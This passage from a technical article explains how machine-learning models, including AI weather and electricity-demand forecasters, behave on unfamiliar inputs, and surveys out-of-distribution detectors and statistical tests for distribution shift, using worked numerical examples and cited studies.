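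The theorem applies better to a broken sensor than to a heatwave. With a training mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C, a 41 °C day is less than one standard deviation above the hottest record. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 per standard deviation, confidence would increase from 0.73 to only about 0.81. The error code −999 is about 146 standard deviations from the mean, where the stated confidence would be almost 1.

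A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant, but this only moves the problem farther from the training data. Dividing by 10, for example, moves the point where confidence reaches 0.9999 from distance 20 to distance 200. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out that layer normalisation prevents the gap between scores from growing forever, whereas batch normalisation, which keeps scores bounded on the training set, may fail to do so on distant inputs. But a bounded gap can still be large enough to produce near-certainty, as a gap of 10 does.

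In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig replaced the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution. Far from the data, the average gap and its standard deviation then grow in proportion to distance, so with two classes the confidence levels off below 1. If both grow by 0.5 per unit, their approximation gives a limit of about 0.83, still well above an even split. The same researchers later showed, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), that adding variance that grows with the cube of distance brings confidence down to equal odds. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describe other classifiers proven to have low confidence far from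 the data, so not all neural classifiers have this problem.

There is also evidence that many ordinary networks make more cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. Predictions moved closer to a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was roughly the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended more on the network's built-in constants. The team found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and could not say exactly when the pattern holds.

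The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a sketch has the same range of pixel values as a photograph. AI weather models have many inputs, so they may be more like Kang's networks than like the operator's one-input model. But none of the eight datasets contained weather data, so it is only a hypothesis that the result extends to heatwaves.

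### What squared error leaves out

A regression model trained on squared error has no confidence to report. For a given input, let c be the number the model returns. Its average squared miss has two parts:

average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (mean of y − c)²

The model can change only the second part, which is smallest when c equals the mean of the outcomes for that input. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the output therefore approaches this conditional mean. The variance affects the loss but is not part of the output, so a forecast of 1,200 MW looks the same whether demand will almost certainly be close to that value or could be 200 MW away.

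The conditional mean is also muted for rare events. Suppose that, given today's weather, there is a 10% chance that hot air will reach the city in five days and bring 41 °C, and a 90% chance that the temperature will be 33 °C. The best forecast under squared error is 33.8 °C. This is 7.2 degrees too cool on the days that reach 41 °C and 0.8 degrees too warm on the others, so the errors average to zero over all days. These errors don't indicate a fault in the model, and they can occur when the input is familiar. If the chance of hot air rises to 95% by the day before, the forecast becomes 40.6 °C, so this kind of muting should mostly disappear at short range. How much it explains AI forecasts of record heat is disputed.

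A model can also give a muted forecast because it has reverted to a constant. Under squared error, the constant that Kang and colleagues describe is the average of the training outcomes. A demand model that reverted to it at 41 °C would forecast about 950 MW, which is typical of a mild day. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than runaway growth, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion. A single muted forecast doesn't show whether the model averaged correctly over possible outcomes or failed to respond to the heat.

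### Feeding on its own output

An AI weather model or climate emulator uses the output of each step as input to the next, so even a small error carries forward. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of 0.1 °C. With a = 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 °C. With a = 1.05, it reaches about 12 °C after the forty steps of a ten-day forecast. Rocha and colleagues argue that a trained network's small fitting errors, which hardly matter in one prediction, compound in this way when the output of one fitted component becomes the input of another. Some growth is correct because the real atmosphere amplifies small differences, so a model that damped all of them would be wrong.

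The multiplier can change once the state leaves the training data. Let x be the temperature's departure from normal, and suppose the training data cover departures of up to 10 degrees. Within that range the model returns 0.9x, so a warm spell fades gradually. Beyond 10 degrees, the network's last linear piece happens to have a slope of 1.1:

next x = 9 + 1.1 × (x − 10) = 1.1x − 2

This piece has a balance point at 20 degrees. A state that starts at 25 degrees moves away from it, slowly at first (25.5, then 26.05), and after forty steps it is about 246 degrees above normal, which is obviously unrealistic. A state that starts at 15 degrees falls instead and is back in the familiar range after eight steps, or two days. If the real heatwave lasted a week, the model ended it much too early, but this may look like a healthy correction because every temperature along the way was plausible.

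The AIFS trains on chains of its own predictions, which expose it to some of its errors. But these chains are at most twelve steps long and start from past weather, so they give it little practice with states unlike those in the past. A climate emulator with six-hour steps would need about 146,000 steps to simulate a century. Over that many steps, even a slight drift can matter, particularly in a warmer climate.

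### When a model is right outside its range

A network can extrapolate correctly if it has learned a relation that still holds outside its training range. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on an interval that includes the corner at zero recovers the function and continues it with almost no error. They say correct extrapolation requires an architecture that can represent the relation exactly and data that determine which version of the relation is right. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data covering only three of them do not determine the other forty-seven.

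Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network learning a linear relation converges to the correct relation everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input had been constant during training or had taken only positive or only negative values. If the grid operator added humidity as an input, years in which every hot day was dry would leave a similar gap. Xu and colleagues also found that building a suitable non-linear step into the network or its inputs helps it extrapolate, but this requires knowing which step is suitable.

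Rocha and colleagues go further and claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is probably too strict for forecasting. Their own GELU network stayed fairly close to x² between 3 and 6, and a forecast within 30 MW would be good enough for the operator even if the model used the wrong formula.

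In these tests, neither a low training loss nor agreement between networks showed that a model had found the right relation. A network of sine units trained on noise-free values of sin(x² + y²) had at most one-sixth the training loss of a ReLU network, but its errors still exceeded 1 when it was tested farther from the centre, even though the function stays between −1 and 1. On a different function, 1/r², the disagreement within an ensemble of ReLU networks was only 9% of the actual error, because all members continued in the same wrong direction.

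A search over explicit formulas recovered the sine function, which fit the training points about thirty orders of magnitude better than the next candidate. Because the sine repeats, the training data already determined the answers for 56% of the distant test points. These points were on average farther from the data than the other distant points, so a distance score would have flagged them more strongly. The result is encouraging for extrapolation, but the data had no noise and the team had included the sine among the search's building blocks. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, although the poor fit showed that it was wrong. Weather records, by contrast, are noisy, and no short formula generates them.

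The operator's forecast for 41 °C gives no such clue. Suppose two cities have identical records up to 35 °C. In the first, air conditioners keep adding 30 MW per degree, and demand at 41 °C is 1,530 MW. In the second, all of them are running at full power by 38 °C, and demand stays at 1,440 MW. Training uses only the records, so the same procedure with the same random starting weights produces the same network for both cities. At 41 °C it forecasts 1,560 MW, which is 30 MW too high in the first city and 120 MW too high in the second. Anything the operator computes from the network and its records, including the disagreement among several retrained networks, is the same for both cities. To tell them apart, the operator would need other information, such as the number of air conditioners and their maximum power.

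## Signals computed for a single input

A score can show that 41 °C is outside the records, which is useful to know before buying power based on the forecast, but no score can show which of the two cities the network is in. Most research on such scores concerns image classifiers. The scores use a classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training data, the disagreement among several networks, or an estimate of how probable the input is.

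### How researchers measure a detector

A detector combines a novelty score with a threshold. To test one, researchers take some inputs from the training distribution and some from elsewhere, and check how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, suppose four familiar days score 0, 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar days score 3 and 6. The unfamiliar day has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

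The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. A second measure is therefore the number of false alarms on familiar inputs at a fixed detection rate, such as 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Image researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass instead, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate, or FPR@95. An FPR@95 of 60% means that the detector misses 60% of unfamiliar inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

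Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of a flag does. Take a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. An operator who makes one forecast a day would get about 21 flags a year, of which three would be correct. To make half the flags correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If 10% of days were unfamiliar, 67% of the original detector's flags would be correct. Flags that are mostly wrong can still be useful if responding takes little effort, such as asking an engineer to look at the forecast, but they are much less useful if each one means paying for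 reserve power.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score for a classifier is its confidence, measured as the highest probability it assigns to any class (the maximum softmax probability). The software flags an input if this probability is below a threshold. This method needs no extra training and works with any classifier, but it relies on the network being less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and ReLU networks can become more confident as inputs get farther from the training data.

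Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose the network that predicts whether a day will require a reserve plant gives scores of 8 and 2 on one day, and 1 and −5 on another. Its confidence is 0.998 on both days. The energy score keeps the overall level of the class scores z₁, z₂ and so on:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The energy is about −8 on one day and −1 on the other, and a high value triggers the flag. This helps if unfamiliar inputs generally produce weak scores, as they did in the networks that Kang and colleagues studied. If the top score instead grows with distance from the training data, the energy falls, and a very strange input can look more familiar than the training inputs.

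*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these scores also fail for inputs that are not extreme. Many familiar pictures are ambiguous. Some photographs in ImageNet, for instance, show several objects, so a network rightly assigns no single label high confidence. The confidence scores separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which were not in the training data, received predictions as confident as those for familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, four scores of this type had an average FPR@95 above 60%, so they missed most of the new pictures.

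The same team tested BART, a language network they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other collections passed as familiar. But one of these collections uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may have judged many of its pairs correctly. If it did, it is debatable whether letting them pass was a failure.

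### Distance to the training data

The operator's distance score becomes harder to define when the model has several inputs, because some combinations of ordinary values are strange. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a list of inputs v, with training average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the inputs vary together, it is

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

With one input, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. Now let the operator receive readings from two stations, both with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C, and with a correlation of 0.95. The distances are then:

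| Station A | Station B | D |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 30 °C | 1.4 |
| 41 °C | 41 °C | 3.0 |
| 30 °C | 10 °C | 9.0 |

Readings of 30 and 10 °C are each ordinary, but the stations almost never differ by 20 degrees, so the combination is much farther from the data than a real heatwave. A threshold of 5 would flag the faulty thermometer but not the heatwave.

The formula assumes that the training data form a single bell-shaped cloud. In a city with only cold winters and hot summers, a mild day could be at the exact centre of the cloud and have a distance of zero, even though no such day had ever occurred. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the new input to the k-th closest stored training input. With k = 1, which is the operator's original score, a single mistaken record of 41 °C would make a real 41 °C day look familiar. A larger k prevents that. The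 result still depends on the units, because someone has to decide how many hectopascals of air pressure count as much as one degree of temperature.

For images, researchers usually measure distance between features, the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer, because distances between raw pixels mean little. With a classifier, they average the features for each class and take the input's distance to the nearest average. The score therefore depends on what the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

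To estimate how much of this error any distance score could avoid, the team trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures. A real detector could not train on the new pictures. Even with the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes. A non-linear classifier might do better, so this result is only an estimate of the limit.

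The rest of the error came largely from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated one set of new pictures from familiar ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others. Someone building an environmental model faces an equivalent problem, because they must decide which of many variables should count before knowing which will become unusual.

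### Disagreement among networks

An analyst can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how far their outputs differ. For forecasts in megawatts, the standard deviation of the outputs is enough. For classifiers, a common measure uses entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a prediction in bits:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

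If two networks both give a 50% chance that a day will require the reserve plant, the average prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. The measure therefore excludes uncertainty that all the networks share, such as whether a 16 °C day is a holiday. It measures uncertainty about which formula is right, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. This differs from the spread of AIFS ENS, whose members all come from one network and are meant to vary as much as the weather does.

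The method works only if networks that agree on the training data disagree on unfamiliar data. They often do, but because they are trained on the same data and usually have the same design, they can also make similar errors, as they did in the test by Rocha and colleagues.

In the standard comparison of these methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks for images, text and advertising clicks on data that differed more and more from the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. With every method, accuracy and the quality of the stated uncertainty both fell as the shift grew. Good calibration on the original data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. Adjusting the advertising network's confidence using held-back data made its probabilities worse under shift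 than leaving them alone.

Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave the best results on most measures, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not match the averaged predictions on strongly shifted images. But most methods still gave confident answers on inputs completely unlike the training data, such as letters shown to a network trained on handwritten digits.

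Results from 2025 make ensembles look less promising as novelty detectors. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while the number of possible unfamiliar inputs stays the same. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks in which only the last layer was uncertain. With more training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. The argument is most convincing for models with few adjustable constants, like that last layer. Several flexible networks could fit a million days below 35 °C and still disagree at 41 °C, because data from those days don't determine the networks' predictions there.

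Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gets many predictions from a single network with less computation. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, used it to look for large errors in a network that predicts how waves spread. The AUROC was 0.526 with 32 runs and 0.642 with two runs. A version that adapts the dropout rate to each input reached 0.816. This comparison covers a single task, but it is one of the few outside classification. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) represents missing knowledge in another way, by training classifiers that can assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. It reports better detection than with traditional approaches.

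### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), how probable an input x is under the training distribution, and the software flags inputs with low estimates. This seems the most direct approach. If the input is a single temperature, a smoothed histogram of the records would be enough. For images or weather maps, researchers train a generative model, a network that learns the distribution well enough to produce new examples.

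Such models can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more probable picture. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore rated a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

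Two other types of generative model showed the same error, as did models trained on clothing, faces and a larger set of photographs. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers. For one type of model, the team explained the difference by the average and variance of the pixel values. Roughly, pictures that vary less can fall in the middle of the distribution of more varied ones.

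A simplified weather example shows how this can happen even with a perfect density model. Let 1,000 stations report independent temperatures, each expressed in standard deviations from its normal value. The log density of a day is a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. On a typical day that sum is about 1,000. If a fault makes every station report exactly its normal value, the sum is zero, and the density is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than on a typical day. A detector that looks for low density would treat the faulty data as extremely familiar. Flagging days with unusually low or high density would work better, since the sum would rarely be outside 900 to 1,100. Li and colleagues warn, however, that "typical" can be defined in several ways, and that the choice of definition can change which inputs are flagged.

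They also make a more basic objection, which is that density alone does not show where an input came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it came from a foreign source depend on the ratio

p(x | foreign source) / p(x | training distribution)

In their example, familiar readings have a mean of 0, foreign ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and +2 are equally improbable under the training distribution, so a detector that uses only p(x) gives them the same score. But +2 is about 7 times as probable under the foreign source as under the familiar one, while −2 is only about 1/400 as probable. The operator could calculate this ratio of foreign to familiar probability for a known fault, such as a thermometer set to Fahrenheit, but not for a source nobody has thought of, because the foreign distribution is unknown.

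### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect novelty detector might not show whether the forecast will be wrong, which is what matters most to the operator. Suppose an error above 50 MW is a problem. The forecast for 41 °C is off by 30 MW in one of the two cities and by 120 MW in the other. The input is equally unfamiliar in both, so a flag would be a false alarm in the first city and a necessary warning in the second.

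Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, therefore propose that a detector should accept the inputs that the classifier in use labels correctly and reject the rest, whatever the cause of the error. Whether an input should be flagged then depends on the classifier. For example, a detector should accept a sketch of a dog if the classifier labels it correctly, but reject a familiar kind of photograph that the classifier gets wrong. It should always reject pictures of new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

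In a comparison of detectors on ImageNet classifiers, no single detector was best for new classes, altered pictures of known classes and ordinary errors. The maximum softmax probability, a simple measure, did well at finding ordinary errors and errors on altered pictures, often better than more advanced methods. Errors on altered pictures were easier to detect when the classifier handled such pictures well in general, so a detector may not compensate for a weak model.

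*ImageNet-OOD* supports this. Complex detectors previously considered the best do about as well as the simple baseline at finding failures, or worse. Even at detecting new classes, they have only a minimal advantage when the test pictures differ from the training data in little except their class. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from detecting differences in style between collections of pictures.

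Li and colleagues criticise the same detectors for a different reason. They accept the goal of finding inputs from another distribution, but object that confidence and feature distance measure something else. Averly and Chao count a confident, correct prediction on a foreign input as a success, whereas Li and colleagues count it as a missed detection. Averly and Chao would also flag an uncertain, wrong prediction on an ambiguous familiar photograph, which Li and colleagues would consider a false alarm.

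Some researchers would say that detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not meant to find all errors. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat detecting misclassified familiar inputs as a separate task, and describe medical diagnosis as a case where novelty matters in itself. A system that cannot detect an unknown disease will diagnose it as a known one. Similarly, an operator's forecast for 41 °C has no support in the records even if it happens to be correct, and an engineer might want to know that. But if a flag is meant to detect novelty, it is misleading to advertise it as a warning of errors, and a test should measure separately how well it detects unfamiliar inputs and how well it detects errors.

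### Limits on learning to detect

Many attempts to improve detectors give the network some experience of unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, the analyst adds pictures from outside the known classes to the training set and trains the network to be maximally uncertain about them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced the network's accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10%, because it had become unsure about pictures it could otherwise have recognised. The equivalent for the operator would be a model that reports high uncertainty for a 37 °C day even though the curve still holds at that temperature.

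A classifier can also have an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The method works when the designers can predict what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. That may be realistic for common sensor faults, but much less so for weather that has never occurred.

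Detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) uses the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a problem is learnable if enough examples will, with high probability, make a method's error almost as small as possible. The paper shows that detection is not learnable in several settings. An extreme case shows why. If unfamiliar inputs could have any distribution, including one that overlaps with the familiar data, no number of familiar examples would determine the boundary between the two.

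Fang also points out that the conditions behind some of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detection works reasonably well in practice although the theory is highly pessimistic. They attribute part of this gap to the strict definition of uniform learnability, which requires a single number of examples to be enough for every problem in a class. If the required number may vary from problem to problem, several of the negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for those cases. Detection is therefore not hopeless in general, but a user still cannot know in advance how many examples are enough.

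Li and colleagues acknowledge that scale also helps. Networks pretrained on more varied data learn more features, so they are more likely to have one that distinguishes a new object from familiar ones. But progress on the hardest sets was very slow, and developers of weather models can't collect more varied data as easily, since there is only one recorded atmosphere.

### Scoring the input together with the forecast

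A forecasting model trained on squared error gives no confidence, so the simplest baseline for classifiers is unavailable. Raonić and colleagues propose a score for this case that uses both the input x and the model's prediction ŷ. It is the logarithm of their joint density under the training data, which has two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

The first term on the right-hand side of the equation is low when the input is rare, and the second is low when the prediction is an unlikely outcome for that input. The 16 °C days, with demand near 750 MW on holidays and 950 MW on working days, show why the second term is useful. If two days in seven are holidays, a model given only the temperature will predict about 890 MW, which almost never occurs. The pair of 16 °C and 890 MW is therefore unfamiliar even though the temperature is familiar, and the forecast will miss by about 60 MW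 on working days and 140 MW on holidays.

The team computes the score with a second network, a diffusion model, trained on pairs of inputs and actual outcomes. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. The software can estimate a given pair's density by following these steps in reverse. The forecasting model is not used in this training, so the method can be added to an existing forecasting model. Each score took between 0.02 and 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor. The team sets the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a few dozen training cases.

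They justify the score with a short argument. Let the average loss under the training distribution be at most ε = 0.0001. By Chebyshev's inequality, the loss can then exceed 0.01 in at most 1% of cases. For nearly all cases, this leads to a bound of the form

loss ≤ 0.01 / p(x, y)

so the possible error grows as the density falls. After a further assumption that the density changes smoothly, the prediction ŷ can replace the unknown outcome y. The team calls this a heuristic, and with good reason. The "nearly all" refers to cases from the training distribution, so the argument guarantees nothing about a 41 °C day. And it limits only how large an error can be, so an unfamiliar pair may still have a small one.

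The evidence is therefore mainly experimental. The team counted an error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the errors on the training cases, and measured how well the score separated large errors from small ones:

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of waves | 0.936 |
| Fluid flow, trained on one type of flow | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, trained on three types | 0.992 |
| Humidity 12 hours ahead | 0.992 |
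| Brain tumours in medical scans | 0.808 |

In the wave task, 4% of all test cases had a large error but were not flagged as unfamiliar, and about 10% were flagged despite a small error. The false alarms are expected, given the one-sided bound.

The mixed fluid task gives the clearest evidence that including the prediction in the score matters. The joint score classified 94.7% of cases correctly, compared with 40.4% for the density of the input alone. One type of flow appeared in the training data, but too rarely for the network to learn it well. The input-only score reasonably rated these flows as the most familiar of all, so it failed to warn of large errors. The joint score flagged these flows. It detected errors here rather than new inputs, although the team labels the flagged cases "out-of-distribution".

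The humidity test is the closest to weather forecasting. The team trained a network on 2016 to 2021 data for a region of South America, taken from MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis, and tested it on data from 2023. The score did not flag the South American cases, but it flagged most of those from Australia and Oceania and all of those from Africa and Asia, where the errors were larger. However, a different continent is a much bigger change than an unusual season in the same place, and the team did not test the score on record-breaking humidity. Three related scores computed from the same diffusion model did slightly better on the humidity test.

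Raonić and colleagues describe the link between score and error as very strong, and show it in plots without giving a correlation coefficient. They also fit an exponential curve to about 64 test cases with known outcomes to convert the score into an estimated error. In one wave example, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02 and the actual error was 0.227. In a fluid example, the estimate was 0.578 ± 0.022 and the actual error was 0.451. The stated range covers only three quarters of the cases used for the fit, so some misses are normal, but this one was almost six times the stated margin. The scores also can't show which of two models is better. One wave model had higher scores than two others but also larger errors.

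Forecasts from deterministic weather models become blurred after several days, and a blurred map is an unlikely outcome even when the starting state is ordinary. The score could therefore fall for almost every long-range forecast, and the threshold would then have to depend on lead time.

The joint score also does not help after concept shift, such as that caused by the spread of air conditioning. The records contain many 30 °C days with demand near 1,200 MW, so the model's forecast of about 1,200 MW for such a day still gets a high score, although actual demand is now much higher.

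## Detecting a shift across many inputs

When days above 30 °C go from 5% to 20% of the year, only their frequency changes, so the shift can be detected from a collection of days but not from a single day. Four hot days in the last twenty, for example, would be evidence of a shift, because at the old frequency four or more would occur only about 1.6% of the time, assuming independent days.

### A two-sample test, step by step

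A two-sample test compares two collections of data. The operator picks a reference window, such as the training records, and a recent window, and then computes a distance between them. One common choice is the energy distance:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are random draws from the reference window, Y and Y′ are random draws from the recent one, and E is the average. The energy distance between two whole distributions is zero only if they are identical.

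Suppose the reference temperatures are {10, 12} and the recent ones are {14, 16}. The differences between the windows are 4, 6, 2 and 4, which average 4. Within each window, the differences are 0, 2, 2 and 0, counting each value paired with itself, which average 1. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6.

To judge whether 6 is large, the operator can use a permutation test, which *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) sets out as an algorithm. The software pools all the days, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. The p-value is the share of these splits whose distance is at least as large as the original. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

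Four days can be divided between two windows of two days in only six ways. Two of these give a distance of 6 (the real grouping and the same grouping with the windows swapped) and the other four give 2, so the p-value is 1/3. No result from such small windows could be convincing. With five days in each window and no overlap in temperature, the p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. With many thousands of days, even a shift too small to matter can give a tiny p-value.

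### Seasons, dependence and new instruments

The shuffling is valid only if the days are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Environmental data usually violate this condition. Normal seasons can trigger an alarm, and if the operator raises the threshold to prevent this, the test will probably also miss a spring that is 3 degrees too warm. Comparing July with earlier Julys avoids the problem, as does subtracting the normal temperature for the date. The normal temperature has to come from the reference years, because an average updated every year absorbs part of the warming.

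Neighbouring days also resemble each other. In a simple model where the correlation between successive days is r, the average of n days is only as informative as that of n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent days. With r = 0.8, a month of 30 days counts as about three. Shuffling single days breaks up the warm and cold spells, so the regrouped windows look more alike than two real months would, and the p-value is too small. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) describes a similar problem in permutation tests for autocorrelation, where the false-alarm rate can be "shockingly different from the nominal level" even in very long series. Dependence can also hide a shift when the recent window begins the day after the reference window ends, because both may contain the same heatwave.

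One remedy is to move whole blocks of consecutive days. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) proves that, for long series, this gives valid tests of whether two series are related. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes a similar method that shifts an entire series in time, keeping its internal order. A year is a natural block for the operator, but it leaves few regroupings. With ten reference years and one recent year, there are eleven ways to choose the recent year, so the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or 9%. A second recent year raises the number of choices to 66 and lowers the limit to 1.5%.

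Dependence between places causes the same problem. A thousand weather stations under one high-pressure system do not provide a thousand independent readings, so a test that shuffles the data should keep each day's readings together.

A new instrument can cause an alarm when the weather has not changed. For example, a replacement thermometer that reads 0.5 °C too high will eventually produce a small p-value. Moving a station from a warming city centre to a cooler airport can also hide a real shift. Comparing the station with its neighbours helps, because a change in the weather should affect them too. The comparison fails if an agency replaces all its instruments at once, or if the change is in shared software, as with ECMWF's switch to Cycle 50r1.

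### Tests for many variables

The energy distance also works for lists of variables, if the absolute difference becomes the distance between two lists. A related measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) defines it as the largest difference between the averages of a function over the two distributions, where the function can be any member of a restricted class. In practice, the software computes it from a kernel k that is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

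MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

With k = exp(−(difference)²/8), the windows {10, 12} and {14, 16} have an MMD² of about 1.16, again counting each value with itself. If the recent window moves to {34, 36}, the energy distance rises from 6 to 46, but MMD² rises only to 1.61, because the kernel is close to zero for any two distant values. With a suitable kernel, however, MMD becomes the energy distance.

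An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old data from new, using half of each window for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. In the operator's case, the best possible classifier would call every day above 30 °C new and every other day old. It would be right on 95% of the old days and 20% of the new ones, or 57.5% overall. On 200 test days, that is 115 correct answers, and guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. The test also shows which days look new.

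Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests in an early systematic study. They altered two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of one class, among other changes. Most tests first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, such as the class probabilities from a trained classifier. The team then counted how many of the simulated shifts each method detected at the 0.05 level:

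| New images | Class probabilities | MMD on raw pixels | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

The class probabilities worked best, even though the method tested each class separately and applied a strict correction for running several tests. The old-or-new classifier did poorly with few images, probably because it needs data for its own training. The tests often detected large shifts from 20 images but sometimes missed small ones even with 10,000. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data streams, which include most weather data, for future work.

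### Harmful and harmless shifts

The shift in the sixes did not harm the digit classifier. Similarly, if mild winters replace 8 °C days with 14 °C days and the operator's model is equally accurate at both temperatures, a test with enough data will detect a shift that requires no action. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggested getting true labels for the inputs that the old-or-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This required roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the full sample would.

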